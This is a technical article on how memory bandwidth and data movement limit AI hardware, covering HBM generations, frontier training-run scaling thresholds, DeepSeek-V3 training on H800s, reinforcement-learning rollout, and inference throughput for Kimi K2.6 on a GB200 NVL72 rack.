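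Smaller transistors make this limit more severe because they fit more arithmetic units into the same area, but the edge stays the same length. The largest GPU dies are already about as big as chipmaking machines can print, so a company that wants more edge has to put more dies in the package. Nvidia did this with Blackwell, which has two dies and eight memory stacks, compared with one die and five stacks in the H100.

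JEDEC has been preparing SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 that puts the same DRAM dies on a different base die with fewer pins. JEDEC aims to match HBM4's throughput, so each pin would have to run faster. SPHBM4 can sit on an ordinary organic substrate instead of silicon. If each stack needs less of the accelerator's edge, designers could fit more stacks.

### Six generations

Ma and Patterson give the following maximum figures for each generation.

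| Generation | Year | Data pins | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Stack bandwidth (GB/s) | Dies per stack | Stack capacity (GB) | Nvidia GPU (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 (8) |
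| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | Rubin (8) |

The bandwidths all agree with the formula, but the table mixes what the standards allow with what companies sold. JEDEC's original HBM2 standard reached only 256 GB/s, and the 2018 update raised this to 307 GB/s. According to JEDEC's announcement, the HBM3 standard already allowed 16 dies and 64 GB, although the first products were much smaller. The table lists 48 GB for HBM3E, well above the 36 GB maximum that Siemens gives.

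The memory in actual GPUs also runs slower or faster than the standards specify. The H100's 3.35 TB/s comes to 670 GB/s for each of its five stacks, or about 5.2 Gb/s per pin, below the HBM3 maximum of 6.4 Gb/s. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s comes to 2.4 TB/s per stack, or 9.4 Gb/s per pin, above the HBM4 standard's 8 Gb/s.

Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, then asked the memory makers for much higher pin speeds to catch up with AMD's competing MI450, according to SemiAnalysis. The new target of 22 TB/s required 10.7 Gb/s per pin. The suppliers struggled to reach that speed, and SemiAnalysis correctly expected the first Rubin GPUs to fall short of the target.

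The next generation after HBM4 is HBM4E. *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a 12-die stack with 48 GB and up to 4 TB/s, which would require almost 16 Gb/s per pin with HBM4's 2,048 pins. Samsung has said HBM5 will double the performance of HBM4E, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests it might do this by doubling the pins to 4,096. After what happened with Rubin, it seems wise to treat such previews as upper limits.

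### The memory wall in 1995

The worry that memory will hold processors back is older than HBM. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, considered a processor with a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. The average time to fetch a piece of data is

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where p is the share of fetches that find their data in the cache, t_c is the cache's access time and t_m is the DRAM's.

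They assumed that the cache hit rate, p, was 99%, that a cache access always took one processor cycle, and that a DRAM access took four at first. Processors were getting 80% faster per year and DRAM 7%, so the DRAM's access time in processor cycles grew by a factor of 1.8/1.07, or about 1.7, per year. The average fetch would then take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since at least one instruction in five accesses memory, a program would hit the wall when the average passed five cycles, after which a faster processor would not make it finish any sooner.

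Wulf and McKee thought their prediction was "probably wrong", because earlier predictions of this kind had all failed. A later critique, *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, identifies the fixed value of p as the main mistake. Designers and programmers can change how often a program has to access DRAM, so that rate need not stay at 1% as processors speed up.

For decode, however, a fixed miss rate is a fair assumption, because a large model's weights don't fit in on-chip memory and the chip has to fetch them again at every step. The delay that Wulf and McKee worried about matters less here, because the order of the weights is known in advance and the chip can request them early, so decode speed is limited by how many bytes arrive per second.

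### How much the gap has grown

Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times as fast from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect this gap to keep growing. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports a larger gap over 20 years, in which peak computing speed rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap between compute and memory bandwidth has shrunk since 2022. The H100 peaks at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 33 trillion for Rubin, or 200 trillion for matrix multiplication if tensor cores emulate 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers. Even the higher figure is only three times the H100's, while bandwidth grew 5.7-fold. But AI developers don't use 64-bit arithmetic, so this comparison has little bearing on the gap they face.

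For AI, a more useful measure is how many operations a GPU can do in the time it takes to read one number from memory. This accounts for shorter numbers needing fewer bytes. The table's values are calculated from Nvidia's dense peak speeds and bandwidths.

| GPU | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Operations per 16-bit number read | Operations per 8-bit number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 51 | – |
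| V100 (2017) | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 278 | – |
| A100 (2020, 80 GB version) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 306 | 306 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 591 | 591 |
| GB200 (2024) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 625 | 625 |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 417 | 911 |

For 4-bit numbers, the GB200 and Rubin have the same values as for 8-bit numbers.

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth rose most with the V100, whose tensor cores multiplied arithmetic speed while bandwidth rose by only a quarter. The ratio hardly changed from the H100 to the GB200. With Rubin, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, 8-bit and 4-bit speed 3.5-fold, and 16-bit speed only 1.6-fold, so the ratio rose by almost half for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but fell by a third for 16-bit numbers.

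In decode with a dense model, ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit when the number of users reaches half the value in the table. That threshold is about 310 users on the GB200. On Rubin, it is about 460 in the shorter formats and 210 in 16-bit arithmetic.

The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.5 in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, after adjusting for the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations per byte of bandwidth, and Rubin can do about 1,800 4-bit ones. Comparing those counts directly gives a sixfold increase, which exaggerates the trend because a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one.

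Bandwidth per GPU rose 26-fold from the P100 to Rubin, or 39% per year, while capacity rose 18-fold. Epoch AI found much slower growth in a 2023 study of 47 AI accelerators, with both quantities doubling about every four years, or 19% per year. The most recent generations explain part of the difference. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of stacks rose 1.6-fold, the pins per stack doubled and the rate per pin rose 1.8-fold. Nvidia can't easily increase the number of stacks again without adding more dies to the package, so keeping up the recent pace depends mostly on the memory makers.

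### HBM gets more expensive

DRAM normally gets cheaper over time, but HBM has not. Ma and Patterson report that its price per GB and its price per GB/s of bandwidth both rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025. For ordinary DDR4 DRAM, the price per GB fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level by 2025, and the price per GB/s fell to 0.45 times. The HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value must be a forecast. Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run, despite the surge in all memory prices in 2026.

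They attribute the rise to the growing difficulty of making and packaging stacks with more and denser dies. The maximum capacity of a stack has grown 16-fold since 2013, because stacks can hold four times as many dies and each die can be four times as dense. Density used to increase fourfold every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, starting from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten. With density growing this slowly, memory makers have to rely more on stacking, which adds manufacturing steps that can go wrong.

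HBM can still be the cheapest memory per unit of bandwidth. SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's Rubin with the Rubin CPX, a design that uses GDDR7, the DRAM in ordinary graphics cards, which costs less than half as much per GB as HBM. The CPX has 128 GB of GDDR7 and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, while Rubin has 288 GB of HBM and was then planned to have 20.5 TB/s. If GDDR7 costs half as much per GB, the CPX's memory costs about 22% as much as Rubin's but provides only 10% of the bandwidth, so HBM costs about half as much per unit of bandwidth.

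The trend is still bad for anyone buying chips for decode. Peak arithmetic per dollar has grown by 40 to 50% per year, so if HBM prices don't fall, memory will make up a growing share of the cost of a chip that keeps the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic.

### Taller stacks and hybrid bonding

Stacks of 16 dies would let a GPU hold larger models and more KV caches. But they add no bandwidth, and one bad connection can ruin the stack. If each die had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 92% of 8-die stacks would work but only 85% of 16-die stacks. Nvidia planned 16-die stacks for Rubin Ultra, the larger version of Rubin, but cut this to 12 because of yield problems at Micron and SK Hynix, according to Wccftech. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports a further cut to 8. This reduces capacity but need not reduce bandwidth.

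Heat is another obstacle. Heat from the lower dies has to pass through all the dies above them, and hot DRAM cells lose their charge faster, so they need refreshing more often. O'Connor estimated that refreshing could use 5 to 10% of a conventional DRAM's bandwidth. HBM reduces this loss by refreshing one part of the memory while other parts keep working.

Hybrid bonding would help with this. It joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder bumps, which makes the stack thinner, lets heat through more easily and allows more connections per unit area. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) describes such packaging methods as necessary for further progress in HBM. However, memory makers are adopting hybrid bonding later than planned. Industry sources quoted in Han's *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (2026) expect competition over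 the next high-capacity stacks to depend on who solves the heat problem.

Faster pins also use more power. At 3 picojoules per bit, Rubin's 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth takes about 470 watts, a fifth to a quarter of the GPU's rated power. Doubling the bandwidth again without reducing the energy per bit would take almost another 500 watts.

### Moving arithmetic closer to the memory

Putting arithmetic circuits into the HBM base die would shorten the path between memory and arithmetic. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would reduce power by a factor of 2 to 3. That saving matters in a data centre with a fixed power supply. The connection between the base die and the DRAM above it would not change, so bandwidth would be the same as in ordinary HBM and a single user's decode would not get faster.

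A custom design that stacks memory directly on the accelerator could also raise bandwidth, because the connections can cover the whole face of the die instead of only its edges. But a processor under a stack of DRAM is hard to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic per byte. That makes sense for a chip that only does decode, but it would be a poor choice for training or prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Memory and processor makers may also have to agree on a standard connection, or each accelerator would need its own kind of memory.

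Processing-in-memory goes further and puts small processors on the DRAM dies, next to the memory cells. Ma and Patterson distinguish it from processing-near-memory, in which memory and processors are on separate dies close together, as in the base-die and 3D designs. They estimate that processing-in-memory gives 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, and processing-near-memory 2 to 5 times. They still prefer the near-memory designs for data centres, mainly because of software.

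With processing-in-memory, each processor works on its own bank of about 32 to 64 MB, so programmers have to divide the model into pieces that fit in a bank and rarely use each other's data. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would have to be split into about 8,000 to 16,000 pieces. In a near-memory design, each piece can be 16 to 32 GB, so the same model needs only 16 to 32 pieces. Language models are easier to divide into these larger pieces because each one can hold whole matrices or large parts of them.

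Their other reasons concern manufacturing. A factory process designed for DRAM makes slower and less efficient processors than one designed for logic, and a memory die can tolerate only a little extra heat. Processors on the memory die also take space from the memory cells, and a special die with few suppliers costs more per GB than a standard one. If the processors and memory are on separate dies, each die can use the process that suits it, and the memory can remain a standard product.

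Patel and Singh are more optimistic about processing-in-memory, which they call "the most promising near-term response to the memory wall", though they see it as a complement to GPUs, not a replacement. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Ma and Patterson complain that some recent papers also use the term for near-memory designs. For processors inside DRAM dies, Ma and Patterson's argument about software seems strong for data centres, but it rests on their experience at Google rather than on a test of the same model on both kinds of hardware. They consider the choice less clear for phones, where models are smaller and serve only one user.

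## A frontier training run: when memory and data movement become the limit

Training reuses each weight far more than decode does. The model processes a batch of tokens, often several million, before each weight update, so a GPU can apply each weight it fetches to thousands of tokens.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. The chip reads both matrices and writes the result, which moves 3n² numbers of b bytes each. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

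2n³ / (3n²b) = 2n / (3b)

For n = 8,192 and 16-bit numbers (b = 2), this is about 2,700 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs only about 300 to be compute-bound, so the matrices could shrink to about 900 × 900 before memory bandwidth became the limit.

Training runs on thousands of GPUs have stayed well above that size. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that in training Falcon-180B, a dense model with 180 billion parameters, each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 matrix. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1,400 FLOP per byte, almost nine times what an A100 needs.

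### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training takes much more memory than the weights alone. For each weight, the GPUs also store a gradient (the slope that the backward pass computes) and data for the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for Adam with 16-bit arithmetic, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises them as follows.

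| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Second copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** |

The 32-bit copy is necessary because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.

The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters, or 3 GB of 16-bit weights. Training it takes 24 GB, plus space for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. *ZeRO* notes that a 32 GB GPU could not train this model with the standard software of 2019. Excluding activations, training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 TB, which would fill 56 Rubin GPUs of 288 GB each, or 200 H100s.

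Developers of frontier models use tens of thousands of GPUs to finish a run in a few months, so they have far more memory than this in total. Memory capacity forces them to divide the model among GPUs but doesn't limit the size of the run, though the traffic between the GPUs might.

### Dividing the work among GPUs

Developers combine four ways of dividing the work. The last column gives the total traffic across the cluster for each weight update, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis.

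| Method | What each GPU holds | What it sends | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the weights, for part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 2N(k − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every weight matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications | 4BLW(k − 1) |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's activations, at every boundary between groups of layers | 2BW(k − 1) |
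| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's activations, to the GPU with its next expert | 2BW(L − 1)(k − 1)/k |

Here N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers, W the model's width and k the number of pieces the method makes. The expert formula assumes one expert per token. Models that use several experts per token send more data.

With data parallelism, each copy of the model computes gradients from its own part of the batch, and the copies then add them up. In this exchange, called an all-reduce, each copy sends and receives about twice the size of the gradients. For a trillion parameters with 16-bit gradients, that is 4 TB per copy in every step. The amount doesn't depend on the batch size, so larger batches reduce the data exchanged per token.

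Tensor parallelism sends the most data. For the same number of pieces, it sends 2L times as much as pipeline parallelism, where L is the number of layers, or 200 times as much in a model with 100 layers. Developers therefore usually keep it within groups of GPUs connected by very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

Pipeline parallelism sends little but can leave GPUs idle, because each group of layers has to wait for the output of the group before it. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into m microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With k groups, the idle share of the time is

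(k − 1) / (k − 1 + m)

With 8 groups, GPUs are idle 88% of the time for a single microbatch and 18% for 32 microbatches. Some schedules remove nearly all of the remaining idle time by filling it with the calculation of weight gradients, which can be postponed because no other group needs them. But smaller microbatches also mean smaller matrices, and the GPU has to reread its weights for each microbatch.

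Each method's traffic grows with the number of pieces it uses, while the number of GPUs is the product of these numbers, so combining several methods keeps traffic down. Falcon-180B's developers used 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 groups of layers, with each group spread over 8 GPUs, for 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Data parallelism alone would have needed 4,096 copies and 65 times as much gradient traffic.

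### Why utilisation falls at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A larger run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time, so each GPU gets a smaller share of every batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this to find when data movement would begin to lower utilisation. Their simplified language model keeps the large matrix multiplications and leaves out smaller operations, including the comparisons between tokens in attention. For each run size, a program tries every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish within three months.

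On H100s in servers of eight, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. For dense models on the older A100, the threshold is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100. Developers can train beyond these thresholds, but each additional GPU then contributes less.

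A dense training run at the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would spread its work thinly across GPUs. The simulation uses the Chinchilla paper's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. At the threshold, the model has 13 trillion parameters and trains on 260 trillion tokens. Finishing in three months at 40% utilisation takes about 6.4 million H100s. If each batch has 4 million tokens, the cluster has more GPUs than a batch has tokens, and the GPUs have to complete a step every 0.12 seconds.

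The run would also cost about $49 billion at $3.50 per H100-hour, the rental price Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote for September 2024. Newer chips would make it cheaper, but a developer could well run out of money before data movement became a serious problem.

### The latency wall

Much larger runs would meet a second limit, which more GPUs can't overcome. Each layer in the simplified model needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and they have to happen one after another. Even a tiny multiplication takes some minimum time, and so does sending its result to another GPU. If this latency is t_L, a step takes at least 4 × L × t_L, and a run has 20N/B steps. A run of duration t can therefore train at most

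N = t × B / (80 × L × t_L)

parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100 and assumed 9 microseconds in all to allow for the network. With 100 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and three months, the formula gives about 440 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The wall is harder to move than the utilisation threshold because latency improves slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, latency has improved less than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since the V100 in 2017.

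### How firm the threshold is

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The dense threshold is 40 times the Grok 4 figure and about 20 times the GPT-6 Astra figure. At fivefold growth per year, the largest runs would reach the threshold in roughly two years.

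That date depends on the assumption that training uses H100s in servers of eight. In the simulation, connecting any number of H100s at NVLink speed would raise the dense threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dividing all latencies by ten would raise it to 10²⁹, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Racks such as the GB200 NVL72 partly achieve the first change by connecting 72 GPUs by NVLink. However, each GB200 also has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed in 16 bits, so it needs more data to stay busy.

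Both limits grow with the square of the training time and the square of the batch size, so training for nine months instead of three would raise them ninefold. Epoch AI found that training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020 and expects them to approach a practical maximum of nine months around 2027.

Batch size is the largest uncertainty. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the gradient, but beyond some size the extra precision hardly helps the model learn. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI also tried a 2024 formula in which it grows as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. For 260 trillion training tokens, this formula gives a batch of about 106 million tokens and moves the threshold to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper rule from DeepSeek moves it to 3 × 10³³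 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

Some other assumptions make the threshold too high. The simulated GPUs never fail, and every expert gets the same number of tokens. Many developers also train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which means more steps for the same compute. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run with the same total compute processes 3.3 times as many tokens, and the model to divide among the GPUs is 3.3 times smaller.

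Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their formulas are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The threshold is a reason to expect larger batches and faster links, but it is too uncertain for predicting when training runs will stop growing.

### DeepSeek-V3 on GPUs with slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek faced limits on data movement at a much smaller scale. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, with NVLink bandwidth reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company designed both the model and its training around this restriction.

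They avoided tensor parallelism in training because it depends most on NVLink. They used pipeline parallelism with a schedule that sends data for one microbatch while the GPU processes another. Each server also had eight network cards, one for each GPU, for InfiniBand, the network between servers.

Expert parallelism still caused a lot of traffic. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one expert that all tokens share. If the 8 experts are on 8 different servers, the token's data crosses the slower InfiniBand network 8 times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most 4 servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once per server, then reaches the right GPUs within each server over NVLink, which is about four times as fast even on the H800. DeepSeek also sent the data to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction, and sent the results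 back in 16 bits.

A rough calculation suggests that the restriction mattered. The cluster processed about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. If the backward pass sends as much data as the forward pass, sending each token to four servers in each of the model's 61 layers takes about 16 GB/s per GPU. Sending each token to eight would take about 32 GB/s, close to the 40 GB/s that InfiniBand delivered in practice.

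The GPUs averaged 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of their 16-bit peak. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports slightly less, 368 trillion, for the same model on ordinary H100s, so DeepSeek reached normal utilisation despite the slower links.

Up to 20 of each GPU's 132 cores handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic, and the GPUs spent about 10% of each step waiting in the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training with full-speed links, so it isn't clear how much of this loss came from the H800's slower links. By contrast, the optimiser's weight update took only 0.3 of each step's 19.9 seconds.

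Newer hardware has done better at this scale. The Megatron Core paper reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300, or 42% and 49% of each GPU's 16-bit peak.

DeepSeek measured 273 billion tokens per day and 19.9 seconds per step, which implies about 63 million tokens per batch, 16 times the 4 million in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas. Their threshold grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks in proportion to the model's sparsity. The larger batch would raise it about 250-fold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so its sparsity is about 18, and the net increase would be about 14-fold. This assumes that the model learned as much per token as it would have with smaller batches, which speed measurements can't show.

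### Reinforcement learning adds decode to training

Predicting the next token of existing text is now only the first stage of training. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the answers, called rollout, is a decode workload, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

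Rollout takes at least half the time in most published measurements, and its share rises as answers get longer. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% of the time per step for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

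With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, the figures in *TAILROLL* (2026) work out to 62%, and *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model trained on code and 91% for one trained on mathematics, rising above 95% when answers could be 32,000 tokens or longer. The share also depends on the model, the hardware and how many answers come close to the maximum length, so it can vary widely even when that maximum is the same.

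Rollout's share of the arithmetic is much smaller than its share of the time. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight and training on it takes 6, so rollout accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every answer. If rollout takes 70% of the time, the GPUs do arithmetic only about a seventh as fast during rollout as during the rest of the step. If utilisation is 40% during the rest of the step, the average over the whole step is about 16%.

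Besides memory bandwidth, a few very long answers can also hold up a training run, because in a standard setup training can't start until the last answer in the rollout is complete. *APRIL* (2025) found that more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while some ran almost to the maximum of 32,768. In *EfficientRollout*'s test, 99% of the answers were complete after 30 seconds, but the last one took 88 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout.

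Better scheduling can recover some of this time without new hardware. *TAILROLL* reduced rollout time by 34% and total step time by 22%. Faster memory would also help with the long answers, because a GPU with only a few answers left still has to read the weights for every token.

If rollout takes 70% of a step and memory bandwidth limits all of it, doubling the bandwidth would shorten the step by 35%, while doubling the arithmetic speed would shorten it by only 15%. In the first stage of training, doubling the bandwidth would save very little time. How much a developer gains from faster memory therefore depends on how the developer divides GPU time between the two stages, which the leading companies seldom publish.

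## Serving a trillion-parameter model: how memory bandwidth limits inference

Answering users' requests involves the same decode work as rollout, but requests often have long inputs, so serving combines compute-bound prefill with memory-bound decode. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated how long each stage takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The example request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which is slightly longer than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

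### Prefill and decode on one rack

Suppose the rack serves B users at once, storing the weights in 4 bits and the KV cache in 8 bits. Its dense peak is 720 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 360 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Applying Kimi K2.6's 32 billion active weights to one user's 8,000-token input takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion FLOP. At the 4-bit peak, that takes 0.71 milliseconds.

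Attention runs in 8 bits and adds

2 × (d_k + d_v) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

operations per token, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value. Both are 128 in Kimi K2.6, which has 61 layers with 64 heads each. An input token has 4,000 tokens before it on average, so attention takes 8 billion FLOP per token and 64 trillion per user, or 0.18 milliseconds. Prefill therefore needs about 0.9 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1 millisecond.

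Prefill moves little data. The rack reads the 500 GB of weights once, in 0.87 milliseconds, and writes each user's 280 MB cache in 0.0005 milliseconds.

In decode, the rack has to read the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens. This takes 868 milliseconds in total, regardless of the number of users. At each step it also reads each user's cache, which covers 8,500 tokens on average and takes up about 300 MB. Reading it 1,000 times takes 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic for the whole answer takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per user, about a third of it for the weights and the rest for attention.

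| Stage, for B users | Arithmetic | Data movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens each | 1B ms | 0.9 + 0.0005B ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens each | 0.3B ms | 868 + 0.5B ms |

Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill for any number of users. In decode, data movement always takes longer than arithmetic, because both its fixed time and its time per user are greater.

### Chunked prefill and the crossover near 870 users

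If the rack finished one stage before starting the other, its arithmetic circuits would be mostly idle during decode and its memory would be mostly idle during prefill. Chunked prefill avoids this by cutting new inputs into pieces and processing each piece together with a decode step for other users. The rack reads each weight once and applies it to both. The time for a batch is then roughly the longer of the total arithmetic and the total data movement. Epoch AI writes this as

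time = max(1B + 0.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

Memory reads and arithmetic take equal time at 869 users. With fewer users, memory bandwidth limits the rack's output. Beyond 869, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users doesn't raise total output above 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or 667,000 tokens per second.

The formula uses 0.5B for decode arithmetic, but the article's text gives 0.3B, which the calculation above supports. The text also describes 0.3B as the time for each decoding step, when it is the time for all 1,000. With 0.3B, the crossover is at about 1,090 users and the maximum output is about 770,000 tokens per second. The crossover is sensitive to such changes because it equals the time to read the weights divided by the difference between the arithmetic time and the cache-reading time per user, which are similar.

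The formula also overstates the overlap. Tokens from different users can share one read of the weights, but each user's attention needs that user's own cache, so it runs as a separate operation. The effect is small at 8,000 tokens but larger for long inputs, and Epoch AI allows for it in its final estimates.

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs instead. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), running both on the same GPUs works better when users need the first token quickly, and separating the two phases works better when the later tokens must come quickly. TaiChi, which combines the two methods, served up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the better of the two.

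### Batching, compressed caches and speculative decoding

Batching raises total output because the weights are read once, in 868 microseconds, for all the users in the batch. In the ideal calculation, 200 users together get about 206,000 tokens per second and 870 users get 667,000. Each user's speed falls slowly as the batch grows until arithmetic becomes the limit, and then falls in inverse proportion to the number of users.

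Real systems show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies quotes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. With 5 requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A throughput figure therefore means little without the speed per user.

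Batching doesn't reduce how much cache must be read for each user, but Kimi K2.6 has a smaller cache because it uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). In each layer, it stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token, plus 64 for the token's position, and all 64 attention heads share them. Storing separate keys and values for every head would take 16,384 numbers, about 28 times as many.

Without this compression, the cache would be about 8.5 GB per user, and reading it 1,000 times would take almost 15 milliseconds. Each read would take about ten times as long as the arithmetic for one user, so the rack would remain memory-bound at any batch size and could produce at most 68,000 tokens per second.

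In exchange, MLA needs more arithmetic. The model computes attention directly on the compressed vectors, because expanding them into keys and values at every decode step would be wasteful. The compressed vectors are longer than ordinary keys and values, so attention in decode takes three to four times as many operations. But the model now does about 240 FLOP per byte of cache instead of 2. The rack needs 625 FLOP per byte to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, so attention in decode is still memory-bound, though by a factor of less than three.

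Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack reads both the weights and the caches. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, which it can do because, as in prefill, the tokens are already available. It keeps the predictions before the first wrong one. The arithmetic done on wrong predictions is wasted, but a memory-bound step would have left that computing capacity idle anyway.

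Epoch AI assumes that good implementations of speculative decoding make decode three times as fast at a given batch size. Dividing the decode part of the data movement by three lowers the crossover from 869 to about 220 users, if the extra arithmetic is negligible. Prefill doesn't get faster, so the whole request becomes only 1.6 to 2 times as fast. Above the crossover, speculative decoding doesn't raise the rack's output.

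### Fitting the calculation to measurements

With all these methods, Epoch AI's ideal rack produces somewhat more than 600,000 tokens per second. At the simple crossover of 869 users, each user would receive a thousand-token answer in 1.3 seconds, far faster than commercial services, which typically deliver 30 to 60 tokens per second.

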